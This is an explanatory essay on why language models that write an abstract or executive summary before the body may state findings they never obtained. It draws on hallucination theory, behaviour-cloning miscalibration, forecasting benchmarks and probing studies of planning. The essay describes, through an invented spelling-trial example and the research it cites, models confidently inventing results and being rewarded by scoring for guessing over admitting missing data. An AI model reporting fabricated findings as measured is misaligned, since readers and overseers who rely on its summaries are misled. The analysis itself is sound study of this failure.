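# Abstracts and executive summaries that language models write before the body they summarise

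## How people write an abstract and how a language model writes one

An abstract is a short summary at the start of a research article. An executive summary opens a longer report and is written for managers, officials or funders who have to act on it. People usually write both last, once they have the findings. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reading order, so when it writes a whole report in one go, it has to state the findings before writing the text that should support them. How far a reader can trust those findings depends on whether the model already had real results or a full draft to work from, or only the request.

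### What a reader takes from the summary

Journals usually limit an abstract to between 150 and 300 words, according to *How to Write a Pathology Research Paper* (2025), and it covers the aims, methods, results and conclusions. Ilyasova's *Last to Be Written, First to Be Read*, a chapter for students of technical writing, distinguishes informative abstracts, which include results and can therefore misreport them, from descriptive abstracts, which leave out results, conclusions and recommendations.

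Executive summaries are longer than abstracts. USC Libraries' *Organizing Your Social Sciences Research Paper* limits them to a tenth of the document's length and no more than ten pages, though Ilyasova puts the usual maximum at about one page. An executive summary covers methods, findings and each recommendation with its justification, in enough detail that a reader can evaluate the report without reading the rest of it. Abstracts rarely contain recommendations. According to Ilyasova, an abstract follows the order and phrasing of the report while an executive summary follows neither, so a reader can't verify a sentence in an executive summary just by searching the report for the same words.

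Most readers of a paper will read only its abstract, according to *Ten simple rules for structuring papers* (2017). Survey evidence partly supports this. Of 1,448 vets who said in the *International Evidence-Based Medicine Survey of the Veterinary Profession* (2016) that they read scientific papers, 76.7% named the abstract among the parts they read most, compared with 67.9% for the conclusions and 59.3% for the discussion. *PRISMA for Abstracts* (2013), a reporting standard for summaries of systematic reviews, lists paywalls, slow connections and foreign-language articles among the reasons a person may be able to read only the abstract. A wrong figure in an opening summary (an abstract or executive summary at the head of a document) can therefore mislead someone who never reads the body, the later sections that should support the summary.

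### Why people write it last

MIT Communication Lab's *When to Write the Abstract* gives the writing order as results, discussion, introduction, abstract. *Finding your scientific story by writing backwards* (2021) also puts the abstract late, with only the title left to write after it. Under its method, the author splits the screen, scrolls through the manuscript in one half, copies key sentences from each section into the other, and then works them into a paragraph.

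Ilyasova relays a slightly different routine. The author rereads the finished report for its purpose, methods, scope, results, conclusions and recommendations, drafts the summary without looking back, then revises it to add what is missing and cut what is superfluous. The summary may not contain anything that is absent from the report. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* (2008) has the same rule for medical journals, although *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (2017) collects many studies that found abstracts breaking it.

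*Systematic Review Reporting* (2023) tells authors to write the abstract first and keep revising it as they write the main text, partly because editors and reviewers look at it before anything else and it deserves more than the last hour before submission. The usual advice is to write the abstract last, but the two methods differ less than they seem to. Under either one, the author checks the final wording against the finished paper, and that check keeps an early draft from misdescribing the paper.

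None of this is visible in the published document, which doesn't record the order in which its parts were written. Keystroke logs give an idea of how much disappears. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 logs, containing 236,033 edits, of people revising abstracts of computer science papers, some written by humans and some by AI. In an average burst of editing, 56% of the edits were deletions or substitutions.

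### Front-to-back generation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. This is front-to-back generation, and nothing in the loop goes back to change a token already in place. If S is the opening summary, B the body and q the request, the probability of the whole document splits into two factors:

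P(S, B | q) = P(S | q) × P(B | S, q)

The equation is ordinary probability and would hold for any pair of texts, but the software also samples from its factors in this order. The model writes the summary from the request alone, then writes the body from the request and the summary, including any errors in the summary. While it writes the summary, the model's internal calculations may anticipate some of the body, but it has no written body to consult.

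The model acquires its probabilities in training, which adjusts it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, much of it finished. A published paper has its abstract at the top, so the model is trained to predict a result when only a title and some names come before it, whereas the person who wrote that result had the tables open. Training therefore gives the model a great deal of practice in how abstracts read, but it does so by having the model predict them before the body, and few human authors would write them in that order.

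Even if a language model imitated published papers perfectly, the bodies it wrote would agree with its summaries only because they mostly do in published papers. That agreement would not be evidence that anyone had run the experiment.

A language model can't go back and revise an abstract within a single pass, but a person can ask for a rewrite, and an AI agent (a model that can act through tools over many steps) can save a report to a file and edit the top later. An agent can also read data or write a draft before it starts the report. A summary at the top of the page is therefore weak evidence about what the model did before writing it.

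### Three cases that look alike on the page

In an invented example, someone asks a model for a report on a school trial of a spelling tool, and the report's abstract states that spelling errors fell 23% among 412 pupils.

Suppose there was no trial. The model wrote the abstract from the request and its training, when neither a body nor a record existed. A record is the data, logs, result files or sources that exist apart from the document and could confirm its claims. This is the no-results case. Both numbers are invented, and rewording the sentence can't fix that. The honest options are to leave the finding out or to run a trial.

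Suppose the trial did take place and the model received its log before it began to write. The log shows that average errors per pupil fell from 10.0 to 8.2, or 18%, so the abstract is wrong by five percentage points. Anyone with the log can find the error in a minute. In this results-first case, the model has a record of the results but has not yet written the body. If the model had given the correct figure, writing the abstract first would have done no harm, because the trial was already finished.

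In the draft-first case, the model writes the abstract after drafting the results section, as a human author would, although the abstract comes first in the finished report. The draft may be in a file or in hidden reasoning, the working text that some models generate before their visible answer. A reader with access to the draft can compare its figure with the one in the abstract. Someone also has to compare the draft with the log, because the model may have written the draft without a log to work from. The draft and the abstract could then both give 23% for a trial that never happened.

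The same sentence could come from any of the three histories, and each needs a different check. Evidence about one also doesn't carry over to the others. An experiment in which models make up findings when asked for a paper with no data is little evidence of how accurately they report a log, and a good score at summarising a finished draft doesn't show that a model will be accurate when it has only a request to work from. A summary can be written before the body but after the work, so critics of summaries written first need to specify whether they mean before the body or before the work.

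Real documents can also mix supported and unsupported claims. For example, the spelling log might contain the error counts but not the number of pupils enrolled. The log would then support the percentage, but the enrolment figure of 412 would have no more support than if there had been no trial.

### When people write the summary early

Conference abstracts are the main exception among those people write. Conferences set abstract deadlines months ahead, and researchers submit what they have. *Unveiling publishing patterns in the European Society of Endocrine Surgeons congress abstracts* (2025) observes that many congress abstracts contain data from studies still under way. The cancer society ASCO has a separate abstract category for "Trials in Progress". Some abstracts promise results but contain none. *Frequency and characteristics of promissory conference abstracts* found that these made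 up 8.7% of the abstracts at 25 Cochrane Colloquia, meetings about systematic reviews in health care, between 1994 and 2020, and that their number generally fell over that period.

Conference abstracts often differ from the papers that follow them. *Dependability of results in conference abstracts of randomized controlled trials in ophthalmology* (Saldanha, Scherer and colleagues, 2016) traced 513 abstracts from eye-research conferences held in 2001–2004. Researchers later published 230 of the trials in full, typically after a year and a half. In 86 pairs, the abstract and the paper reported the same main outcome at the same time point, and the results differed in 47 of those (54.7%), or in 33 if differences under 10% are ignored. In 7 pairs, the direction of the effect or its statistical significance changed.

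Unfinished data cannot fully explain why abstracts differ from full papers. *Prepublication abstract-only reports compared with full-text manuscripts for randomised controlled trials* (Sinopoulou, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) compared 77 pairs from trials of treatments for inflammatory bowel disease, and accepted interim abstracts only where no final version existed. Outcome data differed in 18 pairs, and another 20 abstracts did not report those data, but the conclusions agreed in 75 pairs. The study's own abstract gives 40 pairs with matching outcome data, while its results section gives 39, perhaps because the two follow different counting rules.

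A conference abstract with interim data is a human version of the results-first case, because some of the results already exist. Registered reports are closer to the no-results case, and they leave the findings open. Researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they run the study. Reviewers judge the question and the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. The researchers later add the results and discussion, and change "we will test" to "we tested". *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) counted more than 300 journals that offered this format.

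The psychology journal AMPPS asks authors to write even the results section in advance. They describe every planned analysis, leave placeholders for the numbers, tables and figures, and write alternative branches for analyses that depend on how an earlier one turns out. AMPPS encourages them to try their analysis scripts on simulated data first. For the spelling trial, such a manuscript could give 412 as the planned number of pupils and describe how the researchers would calculate the change in errors, leaving the percentage blank. The abstract is not part of this first submission, because authors write it once the study is complete.

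## What a finding in the summary rests on when no work has been done

A registered report leaves the percentage blank until the trial has run. A language model given only a request for a report on the spelling trial could do the same, but few abstracts in its training text have blanks, so it is more likely to write a number. In theory, whether an ideal model writes that number at the start or the end of the report doesn't affect which texts it produces. The theory doesn't cover how the original authors got their numbers or how much calculation a conclusion takes.

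### Why the order might not matter

The formula for front-to-back generation starts with the summary S, but the same probability also splits with the body B first:

P(S, B) = P(S) × P(B | S) = P(B) × P(S | B)

Suppose that 20% of the reports in a large collection have a summary that gives a fall of 18%, and that 95% of those have the same figure in the results table. The figure then appears in both places in 19% of all the reports. Suppose also that 25% of the reports have the figure in the table, and that 76% of those repeat it in the summary, which is again 19% of the total. A model that had learned these probabilities exactly would write such a report 19% of the time whichever part it wrote first, and nobody could tell from the finished documents which part that was.

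Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply similar reasoning to false statements in general. They trace the errors to fitting the model to a body of text, which would cause them whatever order the model wrote in. An opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" can commit the model to a date it doesn't have, but they argue that, statistically, writing one word at a time matters no more for a model than for a person speaking. They make this comparison "ignoring computation", which is an important condition.

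Some experimental evidence supports this too. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed scientific text did as well as ordinary ones at picking out the real results of neuroscience studies. But the models were scoring finished abstracts rather than writing them, and reversing the whole text is a different change from moving the abstract to the end, so the result only shows that reading direction matters less than one might expect.

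If the argument holds, asking for the body first is little help to someone who has no trial log, because the model would invent a results table and then summarise it accurately.

### Imitating an author who had the results

The training text often contains an abstract without R, the set of results its author had. To predict the abstract well, a model has to spread its probability over all the results the author might have had:

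P(S) = Σ P(R) × P(S | R), summed over every possible R

Leo Gao points out in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that sampling from a sum like this is the same as drawing one possible R at random and then writing as if one had observed it. Behavior cloning means training a system to copy recorded human actions, as when a language model learns to predict human text. If the human had information that the model lacks, the model fills the gap with a guess and copies the human's confidence, and nothing in the output marks the guess.

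Suppose that the model assigns the probabilities in the middle column below to five possible results of the spelling trial, and that authors always report their results correctly.

| Fall in spelling errors | Assumed chance | Chance among published trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 31.25% |
| 18% | 20% | 25% |
| 23% | 15% | 18.75% |
| 40% | 10% | 12.5% |

The average of the middle column is a fall of 13.55%. The abstract will never give that figure, because none of the five imagined authors measured it. Someone with these chances in mind and no data could fairly write that errors would probably fall, perhaps by about 14%, with a 30% chance of no change. The model instead draws one row, and if that is the fourth, it writes without qualification that errors fell 23%, a result that had a 15% chance.

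If somebody then ran the trial, and the assumed chances were right, a figure drawn this way would match the real one 22.5% of the time (the sum of the squared chances). Always writing "no change" would be right more often, 30% of the time. The vaguer claim that errors fell would be right 70% of the time, so most of the overconfidence comes from giving a specific figure.

The uncertainty shows up if one runs the same request many times. Of a hundred reports, about 15 would give 23% and about 30 would show no change. Most people ask for only one report, so they don't see this variation.

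The third column accounts for publication bias. Published abstracts over-represent positive findings because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and a model that copied the published literature perfectly would reproduce this bias. If journals published every trial that found a fall but only a third of those that found no change, the average published fall would be 16.9%, and the chance of reading "no change" would drop from 30% to 12.5%.

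Gao thinks that supplying the missing information in the prompt is generally impractical, because so much of what people know is implicit and the model will silently guess whatever they forget to include. A trial report is easier than most cases because the essential information is in a file that somebody can attach, though Gao's warning still applies to anything the file lacks.

### The model's own figure as evidence

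Once the model has written 23% in the abstract, it bases the rest of the report on that sentence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains what can go wrong when a model trained to predict an expert acts in the expert's place.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In those records, the expert opens each box half the time. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. Its learned probabilities then put the chance of finding the prize at 100%, because every opened box in the records held the prize, but the correct chance is 50%.

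The expert's choice of box 1 is evidence about where the prize is, and a random choice of box 1 is no evidence at all. Ortega and colleagues borrow the notation do(A) from the study of causation for an action that the model chose itself. A calculation using do(A) takes account of what the action causes but does not use the action as a clue to what was already true. The same distinction applies to the abstract:

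P(R = 23% | S = 23%) = 1

P(R = 23% | do(S = 23%)) = 0.15

The top line is right for someone reading an honest published abstract, while the bottom line is right for an abstract that a model has just made up, since writing a number down doesn't change what a trial would find. An ordinary language model can only do the top calculation, because it learned from documents that other people wrote and receives its own words and the user's words in one stream of text. It therefore goes on to write the results table and discussion as if it were an author whose log showed 23%.

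Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert in the records pulled the best arm 60% of the time. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each of two methods. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one run and spent most of the other two on wrong arms. When it treated them as interventions, it was pulling mostly the best arm by the end of all three runs. Six short runs illustrate the difference more than they measure it. The gambling machine is also an easier case than a report, because the model sees whether each pull paid out, while a model writing from a request alone gets no such feedback.

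Using the do() calculation would not fix the report either. The model would fill the results table from the original five probabilities, and the table would contradict the abstract 85% of the time. An attentive reader might at least notice the contradiction, but neither version of the report contains a measurement. Since the abstract's finding has only a 15% chance of being right, it is more sensible to stop and ask for the log.

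In theory, the problem largely goes away when the log is in the prompt. Ortega and colleagues show that when the model can see the otherwise hidden fact, it gets the same answer whether it treats its own words as evidence or as interventions. They expect the difference to be small whenever the model can infer enough about that fact from its observations. Experiments on snowballing errors address how far real models follow an early mistake when they have the means to correct it.

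If the report goes online and a later model trains on it, that model learns the 23% figure as if a person had measured it. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own text only confirms its errors.

### Conclusions that take calculation

In the cases so far, the model lacked information. It can also have all the information but not enough room to work out what follows from it.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. An entry might read 8,633, 89, 97. Whoever made the list chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factorise it to predict the next number. This takes some work with three-digit primes, and with primes hundreds of digits long, no known method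 on an ordinary computer would finish in a useful time. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply them. In theory the two orders have equal probability, but prediction takes far more work when the product comes first.

A language model that writes the abstract first has to state results before it has written out the working. Suppose it has error counts for 412 pupils before and after a trial. To state the percentage change, it has to add up two columns of 412 numbers, divide each total by 412, and compare the averages. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes. If the percentage comes in the first sentence, the model has to do all of that arithmetic internally, before it has written down any subtotals. If it wrote the results section first, it could write down the totals, then the averages of 10.0 and 8.2, and then use those to work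 out the 18% fall.

Letter counting shows the difference on a small scale. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, to reply with only the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They report that DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out and checking each letter, and arrives at 1. They read this mainly as evidence that R1 is the better model for the task, partly because tokens hide individual letters. R1 was also trained differently from V3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working before answering.

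Gao makes a related point about calculators. Suppose a person is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, and a model that is worse at arithmetic copies the person's habits. Although both see the same numbers, the model will use the calculator too seldom and make mistakes with full confidence. Similarly, a researcher can write "errors fell 18%" without showing any working because the working is in a spreadsheet, but a model that imitates the sentence may write it without having done the working.

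A model can do the arithmetic before it starts the abstract, either in hidden reasoning or by running a few lines of code on the log. Without a log, neither method can determine how many spelling mistakes the pupils made, though reasoning may help the model make a better forecast or detect that it has no data.

### Why training rewards a guess

Why doesn't the model simply say that it has no data? Kalai and colleagues argue that both main stages of training push against it.

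The first stage is pretraining, the next-token prediction already described. They prove a lower limit on how often the resulting model makes false statements, even if the text it learned from contained none:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often one would be wrong when using the model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of true and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that would be plausible answers. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. Telling true from false is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing about the person helps one choose between them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should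 expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Many trial results are one-off facts, like birthdays, and the result of a trial that never took place isn't in the training text. Unlike birthdays, though, results follow patterns. A teaching method that worked in ten schools will probably work in an eleventh.

The second stage, post-training, turns the pretrained model into an assistant and often reduces false statements. Kalai and colleagues blame those that remain on the tests developers use to compare models. Of the ten well-known tests they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", and the tenth gives it partial credit at best. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess can't lower the score. For the spelling trial, "23%" has an expected score of 0.15 and "no change" has 0.30, while admitting that there is no data scores zero. If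 a wrong answer lost three points, "no change" would average −1.8 and "23%" would average −2.4, so admitting that there is no data would score highest.

Gao expects reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to correct overconfidence because an overconfident system gets less reward. But that depends on how outcomes are scored. If errors carry no penalty, reinforcement learning would teach the model to guess more.

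*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed follow-up, tested a simple way to cut false answers on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, which would lower its leaderboard rank. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Under the assumed probabilities, two invented abstracts for the spelling trial would agree only 22.5% of the time, so comparing them would usually reveal that they were invented.

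The analysis by Kalai and colleagues covers questions with one right answer, and a report is harder to mark. If the people or programs that grade AI-written reports score a definite finding above a gap, the same incentive to guess would apply, but the analysis does not measure whether they do.

### When an early finding is a good forecast

A finding written before the work could still be a good prediction. Researchers make such predictions whenever they write a hypothesis, and a language model is trained on far more past studies than any of them has read.

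The best-known test is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). For each of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a substantially different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning an increase into a decrease. The task was to pick the real abstract. Luo and colleagues took a model's choice to be the version with the lower perplexity, a measure that is low when the model predicts the text well.

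Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Restricting the human answers to the 20% with the most self-reported expertise on each item raised the human average only to 66.2%. Some of the models were small even for 2024. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the background and methods too. Standard checks for memorised text found no sign that the models had seen the answers. The models were right more often when the gap in perplexity was large, so their confidence was somewhat predictive of their accuracy.

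Luo and colleagues conclude that blending many half-remembered studies into something plausible counts as hallucination when the task is to recall a fact, but is useful for predicting a result that nobody has yet.

However, BrainBench is much easier than writing an abstract from nothing, because the model sees the methods and chooses between two complete answers, one of them correct. For the spelling trial, it would choose between a version in which errors fell and one in which they rose. It wouldn't have to work out whether they fell by 18% or 23%. Models tuned for conversation, which are closer to what people use to write reports, also did slightly worse than the untuned versions.

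Later tests have given mixed results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models two competing ideas for AI research and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even when they could look up papers. Both models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) had a model choose the true conclusion of an experiment from three options. Its prompt gave the aim, treatments, duration, participants and how the researchers recorded the outcomes, far more than most requests for a report contain.

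Of these studies, *SciPredict* (2026) gives the least reason to rely on an early finding. It has 405 tasks drawn from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how confident they were or whether they judged the outcome predictable without an experiment. Human experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable, so a reader could use the experts' confidence to decide which predictions to trust. The result for models disagrees with BrainBench, where confidence did track accuracy, possibly because Luo and colleagues read confidence off the models' probabilities instead of asking for it.

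Forecasts look better when the model has results from similar experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predicted the scores of AI experiments that followed at least two earlier scored ones. The simplest baseline assumed that each experiment would score the same as the last. Models had closed half the gap between that baseline's error and the smallest error possible. If the trend continued, they would close 90% of it by October 2030, give or take about a year.

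*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how much past results help a model predict new ones, using more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving a model knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual outcomes by 0.27. Across 13 models, this could help more than switching to another model or having it reason for longer. So for the spelling trial, logs from five similar trials would probably improve the forecast more than a better model would.

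Even an accurate forecast is not a finding. If the model had written 18% and a later trial had found 18%, the original abstract would still have described 412 pupils whom nobody had tested.

### Models that decline or label the figure

Newer models sometimes decline to answer instead of guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini, a later model, often declined to answer. It made far fewer errors but also gave slightly fewer correct answers.

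Instructions also affect how often models decline to answer. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 how the test would score wrong answers, and the models declined more often as the penalty rose. With a one-point penalty, stating the rule raised all four average scores, most of all for xAI's Grok 4, from 0.02 to 0.22. The models still answered too often. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four had negative scores and would have done better to decline every question.

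This is encouraging but indirect evidence about abstracts. Each SimpleQA question covers a single fact, and a model can easily answer "I don't know". A complete research report is expected to include a results sentence, and a model that declines to answer single questions might still write one without having any results.

A model can also give a number and say what kind of number it is. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for predicting AI experiments in which the model must give the median outcome of a single run, separate comparisons with past experiments from reasoning about mechanisms, and state the main uncertainty. The model must not infer a result from the possibility that the experiment has already taken place. For the spelling trial, the median of the five assumed results is a fall of 10%, and the uncertainty to report would include the 30%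 chance of no fall.

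## Whether the model has planned the body when it writes the summary

If the abstract and the results table of the spelling report both give a fall of 23%, the match doesn't show that the model had worked out the table when it wrote the abstract, because there are simpler explanations. Researchers who look inside language models have found words planned in advance in rhyming couplets, and some trace of the coming subject at the start of a paragraph or document. None of the studies below looked for figures from a table that the model had not yet written.

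### Plan, forecast and commitment

A plan is an internal state that already represents what the table will contain while the model is writing the abstract, and that later causes the model to write the table that way. A forecast represents only what tables in such reports tend to contain, like the five possible results and their chances in the spelling example. Commitment happens later, when the model reaches the table and writes it to match the 23% already on the page. Any of these can produce the same finished report.

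A model that had planned the body would have something to summarise, so its abstract would be more likely to agree with the body. That would not make the abstract more likely to be true, because the model could have planned even the exact figures in an invented table.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) splits planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents a later word before reaching it. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires both, and each must be a cause of what the model writes. Suppose a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" already represents Austin when it reaches "Texas". Removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin", but this wouldn't be planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because the model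 could predict "is" without it. They also point out that a model's later output can be predictable without planning, as when it counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

### Reading the coming text from the activations

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Probing tests what information they contain. A researcher gives the model thousands of prompts, saves the activations at the end of each prompt, and then lets the model respond. A small classifier, the probe, is trained to predict some property of the response from the saved activations. If the probe predicts better than chance on prompts it wasn't trained on, the activations contained information about the response before the model wrote it.

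Dong, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), using eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They chose six properties of a response that its first word would not reveal.

| Kind of attribute | What the probe had to predict | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Length of the response in tokens | No correlation |
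| Structural | Number of steps in a maths solution | No correlation |
| Content | Which of four animals appears in a story | 25% correct |
| Content | Which of five options the model picks after explaining its choice | 20% correct |
| Behavioural | Whether the model gets a hard multiple-choice question right | 50% correct |
| Behavioural | Whether the model's view of a factual statement is right | 50% correct |

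The probes beat guessing on all four classification tasks. On the structural tasks, their predictions correlated strongly with the real values in models tuned for conversation and more weakly in untuned ones. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on another set for the same task, though less well. Within each model family, larger models gave better results.

The multiple-choice result is the most relevant to abstracts because the model gives its answer at the end of the response, after an explanation. The result suggests that some information about a conclusion can exist before the model writes the argument for it.

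However, a probe can succeed even if the model has no plan. Harder maths problems take more steps, so a probe that picked up only difficulty would still forecast the number of steps fairly well. Some examples also came from partway through a response, several tokens before the revealing word, so the scores don't only reflect what the activations contained at the end of the prompt. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the representations they found influence what the model writes.

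Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the animal task. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. Their probe did about as well as the original on Llama-3-8B, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If those activations had contained a plan for a fox, a fox should have appeared in the other story. The animal switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and usually it didn't change at all. The sentences also did little to prepare for a particular animal. One model wrote of a "small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals. The swap covered only one position, so it could have missed a plan spread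 over several, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a good probe score means the model has a plan.

### Why activations predict later words

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why activations predict later words. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something now that it will need only later. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the current word happens to help with later ones too.

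To test how much preparing for later words helps a model, Wu and colleagues changed how models are trained. In ordinary training, an error on a later word can adjust the calculations at an earlier one, so the model can learn to prepare. Their method, myopic training, blocks those adjustments. If a myopic model does nearly as well as an ordinary one, preparation can't matter much.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" first tests an artificial task in which some answers need a sum of ten earlier values, each hard to compute at the last moment. In one version, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003, while a myopic model, trained without any incentive to prepare for later tokens, had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would have given 1.26. Models can therefore learn to prepare when a task demands it, which the paper calls pre-caching. On natural text, small models such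 as GPT-2 did much less of this. The better explanation seemed to be breadcrumbs, meaning that the computation a model does for the current token also happens to help with later ones. Pre-caching increased with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a follow-up study on Google's Gemma 2, also favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-cached features contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features that served the immediate next token.

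How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task it was trained on. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from an artificial grammar computed mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network held comparatively more information about later steps. A wrong first turn can ruin a path, so training on that task rewards looking ahead. In most prose, the next few words depend much less on what comes pages later.

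### Changing the planned word

Rhyme gives the clearest evidence of planning, because a poet who waits until the end of a line to think of a rhyme may find that no word fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of activation for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers had expected it to pick the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

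When they then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" much more often and also changed the words before it, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they injected the pattern for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the couplet they examined in detail, the change had an effect only when they made it at the line break. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since the planned word caused the ending and also shaped the words leading up to it.

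Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their tools miss some plans. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are a biased sample.

Results from open models disagree. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning universal. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over many lines with the new rhyme, subtracted the average for the old one, and added the difference to its activations at a single token. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line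 of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line led up to that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen are more sceptical. In Qwen-3 models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, they could switch the rhyme about 40% of the time, but the new words mid-line led up to the new rhyme no better than the old ones had. They found planning over a shorter distance more easily. The 14-billion-parameter model represented "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B improvised when solving the same kind of rhyming task as Claude.

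Ma and Rui (2026) suggest a reason for the disagreement in *Where's the Plan?*. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families. When they replaced the activations there with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The output of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout, even though the line break held the same information.

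Much of the success in the 23 models came from changing activations at that last word, the one the model has to rhyme with. This is close to changing the word itself, so it doesn't require the model to have picked an ending in advance. An abstract could work the same way. Just as a model can look back at "grab it" whenever it needs a rhyme, it can look back at "23%" when it gets to the results table, so the figures can match across several pages without a plan.

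### Paragraphs and whole documents

The results table may be thousands of tokens from the abstract, while a rhyme is about eight tokens from the line break. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes already did no better at eight tokens ahead than predictions from word frequencies alone. But a model might represent the gist of a passage without its exact words.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations contain the gist of a paragraph it has not yet written. They took activations from the break between two paragraphs written by Llama 3.2 3B and tried to reconstruct the second paragraph from them. In one method, they copied the activations into a blank run of the same model and let it continue. In the other, a trained map converted the activations into a code that a separate program turned back into text. The first method scored 0.43 for similarity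 to the real paragraph, and the second scored 0.55. Text generated from a blank prompt scored 0.20, and a fresh attempt with the full context scored 0.82. Revealing the first five tokens of the paragraph gave 0.50, so the activations were about as informative as those five tokens.

Few of the reconstructions preserved the original's details. 15% of those from the first method and 3% of those from the second shared facts with the original at a moderate level of detail, compared with 79% of fresh attempts with the full context.

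Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole response from activations at the end of the prompt. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to examining a model as it starts an abstract. The reconstructed outline matched the response's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal detail with the response in only 24%. Matching the subject is weak evidence of a plan, since the prompt usually reveals the subject.

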